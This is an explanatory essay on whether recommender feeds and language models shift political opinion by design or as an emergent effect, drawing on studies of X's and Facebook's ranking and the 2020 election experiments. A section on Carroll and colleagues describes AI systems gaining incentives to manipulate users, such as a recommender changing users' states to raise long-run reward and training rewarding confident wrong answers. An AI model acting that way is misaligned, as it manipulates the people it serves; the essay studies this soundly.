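# Whether AI systems shape opinion by design or as an emergent effect

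## What it means for an influence on opinion to be intended or emergent

Many people now get political material through recommender systems and language models. A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to it. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use recommender systems to produce their feeds. A language model generates text, and chatbots built on language models answer questions about elections, laws and wars. Both kinds of system can shape opinion by changing people's beliefs, attitudes or priorities, whether or not anyone wanted the change. People who agree that such a change has happened often disagree about its origin. Some attribute it to the aims of an owner or a company. Others call it emergent, meaning that it arose from data, feedback or optimisation without anyone aiming at it.

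The disagreement is hard to settle partly because nearly every stage of building these systems combines human decisions with machine learning.

### How people build a recommender

A feed starts from far more posts than anyone could read. For each request, the system that X made public in 2023 gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated, for every candidate, the probability that this user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the products and sorted the posts by the total. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight. In the 2023 release a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. No major platform had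 published its formula before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

The software learns the probabilities from past engagement, meaning measured responses such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, reduces the prediction to one question: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? Nobody at the company writes down what makes a post appealing. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on a social media platform, describes software that learns numerical features of users and posts to maximise engagement. A feature might track humour or toxicity, but people generally cannot interpret these features.

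Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from setting its weight, which is a judgement by the platform. People also choose which reactions to count, how much variety a feed should have and which kinds of post to push down. All of these choices depend on an earlier one, to rank by engagement. Narayanan explains that engagement appeals to companies because it gives them feedback on every post, whereas they have no good way to connect their goals of revenue and returning users to the placing of one post in one feed.

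Users' responses to the feed then shape what it shows next, because those responses become training data and authors write more posts like the ones they notice spreading. Narayanan compares the result to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everybody down although no driver wants that. He thinks negativity on Twitter comes from the users and the algorithm interacting, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it comes from.

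### How people build a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. People choose and filter the collection, but the model also picks up arguments and rhetorical habits that nobody selected. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels, for example, contain manipulation, which developers may struggle to filter out because it can be subtle. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

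Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply example answers and have people rate the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. People choose the raters and their guidelines. The system learns which features of an answer earn approval, and these may differ from those the developers had in mind. Carroll and colleagues discuss a confident tone as one possible example, since it may win approval for wrong answers.

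A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's message. Someone chooses every sentence in it, and it can mention politics explicitly, unlike a ranking weight such as 13.5, which doesn't show why anyone chose it. But how the model responds to an instruction depends on its earlier training, so a sentence meant for one topic may change answers on others.

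### One weight, four histories

An invented case shows how little the machinery alone reveals. Suppose a social network ranks posts by predicted likes and comments, and a like counts 1. Two posts about a carbon tax compete for the top of a reader's feed. One defends the tax, and the reader has a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting. The other attacks the tax, with chances of 6% and 3%. If a comment also counts 1, the defence scores 0.11 and the attack 0.09. If a comment counts 10, the scores are 0.20 and 0.36 and the attack comes first. (The order flips once a comment counts more than 2.) Suppose that attacks on the tax draw more comments than defences all over the network, so that the weight of 10 lifts them everywhere, and that support for the tax among users then falls by two points. The weight could have come about like this:

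- The owner opposes the tax, knows that attacks on it attract comments, and orders the weight of 10 for that reason. The fall in support is an intended effect, because someone with control over the system aimed at it.
- A product team wants livelier conversation. Its trial shows more comments and also a tilt against the tax, and the managers read the results and launch anyway. They have accepted a foreseen side effect.
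- The team raises the weight for the same reason, but nobody examines what happens to political posts. The effect is emergent, yet it traces to a decision that particular people made on a particular day.
- Nobody picks the number. Tuning software tries thousands of combinations of weights and keeps the one that lengthens visits most, while authors who see attacks doing well produce more of them. Here the effect is emergent and traces to no single choice. If it builds up gradually through such loops, it is a case of structural drift.

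The weight, the feed and the two lost points could be the same in each case. Only the people's knowledge and aims differ, so evidence about those has to come from somewhere other than the weight.

Whether an effect came from "no single choice" is a matter of degree. Somebody decided to run the tuning software and set it to lengthen visits, and a critic who goes back far enough can always find a human decision. The description still fits when no single decision, as the person making it understood it, had much to do with the effect. Narayanan gives an example from Netflix. Some users complained that the company seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, and Netflix replied that it did not ask for anyone's race. Both claims could be true, because viewing habits partly reflect race, and software that personalises by viewing history can therefore reconstruct something close to racial categories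 without being told to.

### Why a designed cause is not a designed effect

A person who sets a weight does not necessarily design the result. Before 2012, as Narayanan recounts, YouTube optimised for the rate at which people clicked on videos. Clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, so YouTube switched to expected watch time. The company had chosen the click objective deliberately, but the switch suggests that it did not want the clickbait that followed.

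Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and measured the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. About 74% of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried widened the gap. Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero achieved only 6.9% of the improvement they got from a rule that holds a post back until the software predicts enough replies and quotes. They explain that when predicted reactions are added together, more of one can make up for less of another, so a post with many predicted likes can still score well with few predicted replies. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, but in the simulation this change did not affect the gap by a statistically significant amount.

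An engineer could therefore adjust these weights with good intentions and make matters worse, or have no meaningful effect. The finding is limited because it comes from simulated users and concerns exposure rather than opinion. It also treats replies as a sign of thought, although Narayanan notes that divisive posts reliably attract comments. But if the finding is even roughly right, we can't infer that someone chose the outcome from the fact that someone chose the weight.

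The opposite mistake is to infer a strange motive from a strange result. Narayanan mentions online advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus. He thinks they almost certainly result from optimising for click rates, not from malice. Click rates for advertisements are so low that an image can succeed by attracting a few clicks out of morbid curiosity.

An effect can also change category while the code stays the same. In the version of the carbon-tax story where nobody looked, an analyst might find the tilt a year later. If the managers then keep the weight because comments are good for business, the effect becomes a foreseen side effect. If the owner likes the tilt and forbids anyone to change the weight, the effect becomes intended. An intended effect can also become unintended when new managers inherit a weight and nobody remembers what it was for. So a claim about intention needs to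 specify a person and a time, because an analyst may know about a tilt for months before anyone with authority over the weight does.

Companies can also miss an effect without being careless. Their standard method is the A/B test, in which they change the system for a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. Narayanan observes that the method relies on each user's behaviour being independent of other users'. Damage to public debate reaches both groups, so comparing them may not reveal it.

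### Incentives, the intent of a system and the intent of people

Writers on AI also apply the word "intent" to the software itself, which can cause confusion. Carroll and colleagues distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour would increase its reward, or reduce its loss, in training. They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training rewards. If a path runs from a decision through some fact to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that fact. For example, a recommender might pick posts based on a user's current state and receive a reward for each response. If training maximises total reward over many days, one path runs from today's post, through the user's state tomorrow, to tomorrow's reward, so changing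 the user can increase the total.

An incentive to influence opinion does not mean that a system will act on it. The system may not learn the behaviour because training is too short, the data too limited or the model too weak, or because training settles on something else that works well enough. Influence can also occur without such an incentive, since a language model may imitate manipulative text. Carroll and colleagues therefore use "intent" only when an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. One definition they review, by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Researchers have no agreed way to test for intent. Foresight, for example, is hard to test because it depends on a model of the world that in many systems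 exists only implicitly, inside the network.

Human intent and system intent can each occur without the other. An owner who has engineers hard-code a boost for his own posts has an aim, but the boost involves no learning or planning. A recommender trained to maximise viewing over months might shift its users' tastes even though everyone at the company would be appalled to learn of it. If the designers discover such an incentive and leave it in place, any influence it produces is a foreseen side effect of their decision, whether or not the system itself is said to intend it. Ascribing intent to a system implies nothing about consciousness or moral standing, and Carroll and colleagues insist that it does not release designers from responsibility for the system's safety.

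### The main views

People have suspected X of deliberately steering opinion under two managements. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* records accusations that Elon Musk, the current owner, has raised his own reach and that of accounts close to his views, and notes that many conservatives felt restricted when Jack Dorsey ran the company. A platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, and small interventions can have large effects. In a simplified simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely affected its reach, while a 20% cut reduced the reach tenfold. But a user's sense of suppression is weak evidence, because reach varies enormously by chance. Published code is also limited evidence, because it can be incomplete. In August 2026 X released the parameters that weigh different signals but, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm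 to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, withheld systems that use Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, to predict whether posts break the rules.

A feed's main input is records of user behaviour, but somebody chooses which behaviour to record. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs up or down because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. A feed also magnifies differences in how users respond. According to Narayanan, a post that is 10% more engaging than another may end up with a hundred times the reach. Even so, many technologists prefer to think of their systems as mirrors, with a feed reflecting what users respond to and a language model reflecting what people have written. Narayanan finds this attitude in Facebook's engineering culture, where staff aimed at neutrality between kinds of content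 and trusted the algorithm to discover what people want.

A third account attributes influence on opinion to optimisation and competition. If every company must hold attention to survive, and the content that holds attention happens to favour some views, platforms can influence opinion without any executive having a political aim. TikTok's success pushed its rivals towards feeds that depend more on algorithms, and Narayanan doubts that a mainstream platform could now offer only a chronological one. Carroll and colleagues add that even when a system optimises only short-term measures, the company's repeated retraining and tuning might select for versions that change users in ways that are profitable over the long run. This account probably explains the most about why platforms resemble one another. It explains less about why a particular company kept a setting after learning its effects, which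 is still a decision even under competitive pressure.

Others hold that the distinction matters less than the result. The readers in the carbon-tax example end up with the same opinions either way, and a definition of harm centred on people would depend on the effect on those readers, not on the origin of the weight. Some definitions of manipulation require intention. Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including and omitting this requirement, because nobody can yet measure a system's intent reliably, but a definition without it may cover behaviour that a system produced by accident while exploring. Calling all influence manipulation would be worse, since a program that teaches mathematics is useful because it changes what students believe. The origin of an effect also affects how it can be removed. An owner can quickly withdraw an order, but a bias that a model learned from its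 users' behaviour may return the next time engineers retrain it on the same data.

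## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook re-weighted its main feed, the News Feed, to favour what the company called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from a large set of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The documents include memos, research notes and employees' comments. Outsiders can easily misread them, as a former employee warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, but they are still the best record of what people inside the company knew and when.

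### Why Facebook changed the feed

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that employees feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. A team that studied the decline never fully explained it, but concluded that the amount of video and other professional content probably contributed.

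Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly said the change was meant to improve people's well-being. He cited research that passively watching media was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. The two motives, neither of them political, were compatible, since an employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

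### How the scoring worked

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a team built the first version of the MSI scale in little more than a month. Employees based the weights partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The weights also reflected how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write, which employees predicted from experiments in which Facebook had given people extra likes or comments.

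In the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare with no added text. An RSVP to an event earned 15, though Hagey and Horwitz give 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so a furious comment could earn as much as a kind one. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they only shared a group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

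These points defined what Facebook wanted to increase, and the software ranked posts by predicted responses, as in the carbon-tax example. The real system used thousands of signals, but two invented posts can show the effect of the points. Suppose a town councillor writes a calm post explaining a new bus timetable and a divisive one saying that the timetable's opponents despise people without cars.

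| Response | Points | Calm post: chance | Calm post: score | Divisive post: chance | Divisive post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | | 1.80 |

If every response counted as one point, the calm post would score 0.24 and the divisive post 0.20. Under the MSI points, the divisive post scores nearly three times as much as the calm one, and two thirds of the divisive post's score comes from comments.

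The closeness multiplier could reverse this order. If the divisive post came from a stranger, its score would fall to 0.54, below an undiscounted calm post from a friend. That part of the design matched Zuckerberg's stated purpose. But Facebook also used a prediction that employees called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. If a reshare leads to an average of 20 more points for the calm post and 40 for the divisive one, multiplying by the chances of a reshare adds 0.20 and 1.20. The stranger's divisive post then ranks higher again, with 1.74 points to the calm post's 0.85.

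### What staff and political parties reported

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 indicated it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own research supported him. In November an employee found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on those links when they had more negative comments, and then found the same pattern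 for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The employee warned that some publishers would exploit it.

Political parties described a similar incentive. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new algorithm had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

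Outside data only partly support the parties' account. In a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished, Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared Polish parties' official pages over time. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski left out unofficial pages, where much of the partisan fighting took place. There is therefore stronger evidence that Facebook rewarded attacks than that this reward changed what parties wrote, because the evidence for the change comes mainly from the parties themselves.

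It is also unclear whether the change favoured one side. Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for suppressing conservative material. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes research that found a shift in the Republicans' favour in late 2018. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. The shift also came most of a year after the launch.

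### Which fixes the company adopted

Employees started proposing remedies soon after these reports. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others worked on downstream MSI, and in early tests, reducing its role for civic and health information cut the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

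Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but did not want to launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Civic content already had the fix, which limited how much political material his refusal affected. But he made the decision after a briefing about false and divisive posts, and he gave engagement as the reason.

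The emoji weights took longer to change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That July, employees proposed cutting the weight of several emoji to one like or zero, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. A later proposal to reduce the angry emoji's weight also failed. In 2020, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, then set "angry" to zero that September. Users saw less misinformation and graphic violence afterwards, and their activity did not change.

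Facebook may also have delayed some remedies because of political concerns. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin conclude from internal documents that the company withheld changes for that reason. Facebook denied withholding any change because of its effect on one party.

Whether Facebook failed to foresee the political effects or accepted them depends on the date. The evidence suggests that it had not foreseen them when it launched the change in January 2018. James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. It ran three tests on groups of users beforehand, but such short tests are poorly suited to detecting how publishers and parties will adapt over many months. The one relevant early warning concerned the emoji weights. An employee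 wrote that favouring controversial posts might inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." The warning did not cover changes in how parties would campaign.

By April 2019 Facebook's researchers had written down both the mechanism and the political parties' complaints. The extra reach that reaction weights gave to angry political posts between then and September 2020 is best described as a foreseen side effect, although the reporting doesn't establish which executives turned down the emoji proposals. It does establish that Zuckerberg had decided by April 2020 to keep using downstream MSI for content outside the exempted categories.

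Facebook could also act faster when a ranking weight reduced usage. Metz reports that in April 2018 the company found MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and that by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. The comparison is imperfect because a fall in daily users is easier to measure than damage to political debate.

Facebook's public replies mostly addressed a stronger accusation, that it deliberately promoted anger for profit. Zuckerberg called this "deeply illogical", arguing that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Both statements could be true even if Facebook never wanted the anger but kept ranking weights that promoted it. Facebook's spokespeople also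 argued that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that polarisation was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular. This argument concerns whether the ranking changed opinions, which the internal reports on posts and parties did not measure.

### The 2020 election experiment

Andrew Guess and colleagues directly tested how feed ranking affects opinion in a study that *Science* published in 2023. The study was part of a collaboration between university researchers and Meta, Facebook's parent company. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they randomly assigned consenting users in the United States to keep their ranked feed or get a chronological one, with the newest posts first. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

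*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from the Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the chronological feed changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% from a base of 2.6% of the feed. Posts with uncivil content fell by 43%. People with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platform, 37% more than the average US user compared with 73% more for those with the ranked feed. But the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation over issues, hostility between partisans or political knowledge.

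A parallel experiment tested a mechanism closer to the 2018 change by removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. Polarisation did not change significantly, but people knew less about the news.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the research had found "no detectable impact" of the algorithms on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs (Graham, 2024, *Is big tech harming society?*). Some of the researchers objected strongly to his description, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said nobody knew why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may be too short, people have other sources of information, and the platforms had already existed for many years. Switching an algorithmic feed off may therefore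 reveal less about its effects than switching one on.

The experiment is also limited evidence about the 2018 change. By the time it began, Facebook had removed downstream MSI for civic content and was about to stop counting angry reactions, so participants did not have the feed that the parties had complained about. Parties and publishers had also had more than two years to learn which posts ranked well. Both groups in the experiment saw posts from these parties and publishers, so the comparison, like an A/B test, could not measure any effect of the ranking on what they chose to post.

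Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the election, some of which demoted untrustworthy news, so the ranked feed in the experiment differed from the usual one. Jackson, who co-wrote a leaked congressional memo on 12 of the measures, describes some of them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). One demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November, before the experiment ended.

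Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, a period that covers a little over half of the experiment. Guess's team reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Even if the whole 24% applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have contained roughly 22% less. This is a rough check, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election falsehoods could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

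Guess and his co-authors stood by their conclusions, replying that their study had compared a chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time and that their paper had warned that another ranking might give different results. Meta said it had told the researchers about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The editor of *Science* saw no need for a correction but published an editorial to alert readers to the dispute.

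The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from untrustworthy news. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, since nobody has shown that the usual feed would have changed people's attitudes. But that finding applies to an unusual version of the feed during an unusual election.

### Political content since 2021

Facebook began to reduce political content after surveying its users and facing criticism over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Employees had been proposing similar changes since 2019. News became less visible over the following years, which *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm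 Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes to the ranking.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would phase political content back into its feeds in a more personalised way, using signals such as likes and views. It also said it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States.

Outsiders still struggle to measure the effects of such decisions. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines several of Facebook's past interventions, but it measures everything published by the pages a user follows, not the posts that reached the user's feed. Facebook also tends to introduce changes gradually and alongside others, sometimes during an election, so it is hard to attribute a shift in exposure to any one change.

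## The political tilt of the Twitter and X feed

The 2020 election experiment took a ranked feed away from Facebook users. On X, researchers could also test the effect of giving users a ranked feed, because the platform let them choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Studies of the platform deal with two effects that people often confuse. One is a broad tilt, in which ranking increases the reach of the political right more than that of the left. The other is the unusual reach of posts by Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022. The tilt existed before he owned the company, so a boost for his account cannot have been its original cause.

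### The tilt under Twitter's earlier owners

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the group's size as about two million. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter employees and outside academics, used this group in a study published in 2022 to compare the reach of political accounts with and without ranking. The study, which was not limited to the United States, found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. It found no evidence that ranking amplified accounts belonging to extreme groups.

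Because Twitter had chosen the group at random, the difference came from the ranking and not from who preferred which feed. The comparison does not show which part of the ranking caused the difference, and it measured reach, not opinion.

There is little reason to think that Twitter's managers wanted this result. Many conservatives accused them of the opposite bias, and Twitter staff helped to publish the finding. The tilt could have arisen unintentionally if posts from the right drew more of the reactions that the formula counts, as attacks on the carbon tax did in the invented example. But Twitter employees had measured the tilt by 2022. If managers read the results and left the ranking unchanged, the tilt became a foreseen side effect.

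### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report an experiment, run without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, that measured opinions as well as posts. The survey company YouGov recruited people in the United States who said they used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

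This gave the researchers two experiments. They could compare people who stayed on their original feed with those who switched to the other, separately for the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched ranking on | Change from switching on | Change from switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
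| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative towards Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

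All four changes from switching ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off was. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index, which guards against picking out a few lucky results. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This is small for one person, but it happened in only seven weeks, and the ranked feed was the default for every user.

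Switching ranking off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This null result came from the larger of the two groups, so a small sample does not explain it. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the two groups' responses differ by more than chance would produce.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. This fits the Facebook experiment, which looked mainly at similarly slow-moving attitudes. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X in which researchers did change hostility by moving posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed.

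The researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. In relative terms, conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1% more likely. As a share of the feed, conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%, so participants saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in either feed. "Tilt" here means a shift relative to the chronological feed, not a conservative majority.

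Ranking also changed whose posts users saw. Posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27.4% more likely. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed.

Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Although the relative change was larger for Democrats, the shift in attitudes seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. People already inclined to agree may simply be easier to persuade. How much a feed changes exposure is therefore not a reliable guide to how much it changes opinion.

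### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

The researchers' explanation begins with the accounts people follow. With permission, they collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Participants who had switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative accounts afterwards, especially those of conservative activists. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

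Suppose a user who has always read posts in chronological order turns ranking on. The ranked feed includes posts from strangers, and the user enjoys one with thousands of likes by a conservative activist and follows the activist. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows everything from followed accounts. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years before the study would already have followed many accounts this way, and switching ranking off would not undo those follows.

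Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of both groups at the end of the experiment, including those that participants had not been using. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common, and posts by conservative activists 28% more common, in the feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in the feeds of people who had not. The same comparison showed no relationship before the experiment.

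This is good evidence for why the effect persists, but it is weaker as an explanation of the whole effect. Only 3.7% of people began following a conservative account because of the switch, while larger numbers changed their views on Trump and Zelensky. The estimates are imprecise enough to overlap, but direct exposure to ranked posts probably contributed to the effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry could have another explanation, because people had chosen their starting feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for serious news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences left the results much the same, but it could not correct for unmeasured traits. For example, people who deliberately avoid ranking may want more control over what they read, and may react differently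 when they lose it. Because random assignment only ensures a fair comparison within each starting group, the evidence that switching the algorithm on moved people to the right is stronger than the explanation for why switching it off did nothing.

The experiment has other limits. Most participants reported their own compliance, and 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Effects on occasional users are probably smaller. X could have altered the ranking during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing. The study took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it provides no direct evidence about the feed during the 2024 campaign.

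### Anger and the political right

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users to study whether people wanted the posts that the platform selected for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

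Participants judged that 62% of political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 44% of the ranked political posts and 37% of the chronological ones. Reading the ranked posts left people feeling worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side.

Across all subjects, users liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed. For 22% of the political posts in the ranked feed, users did not want to see posts like them, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

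One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 posts that each person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because posts from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An engineer who adopted this rule to reduce hostility could unintentionally narrow the range of political views people see.

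The team did not set out to measure a left-right tilt, but participants' ratings showed one. Participants placed 16% of the political posts in their chronological feeds on the right or far right, compared with 23% in their ranked feeds. The share on the left or far left stayed at about 43%. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern a few months later, using different participants and a different way of classifying posts. The sample leaned left, and left-leaning participants accounted for the change. Posts from the right made up 8% of the political posts in their chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds.

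Efstratiou's team reanalysed the same data to find out which accounts had benefited and why. They matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones to correct for the sample's lean. They classified each account by the politics of the participants who followed it, and counted how many participants saw it in each feed. Ranking made accounts on the right more visible and accounts on the left less visible. The accounts that lost the most visibility included news organisations such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, and many of those that gained the most were provocateurs and influencers.

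The team then compared 2,667 accounts while holding other characteristics constant, using a language model to judge whether each post was stirring up conflict. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying the company. Once the analysis allowed for these and other characteristics, leaning right no longer predicted any gain. Right-leaning accounts posted agitating material more often, in 30% of their posts, against 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected from their share of the sample, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, about half the expected number.

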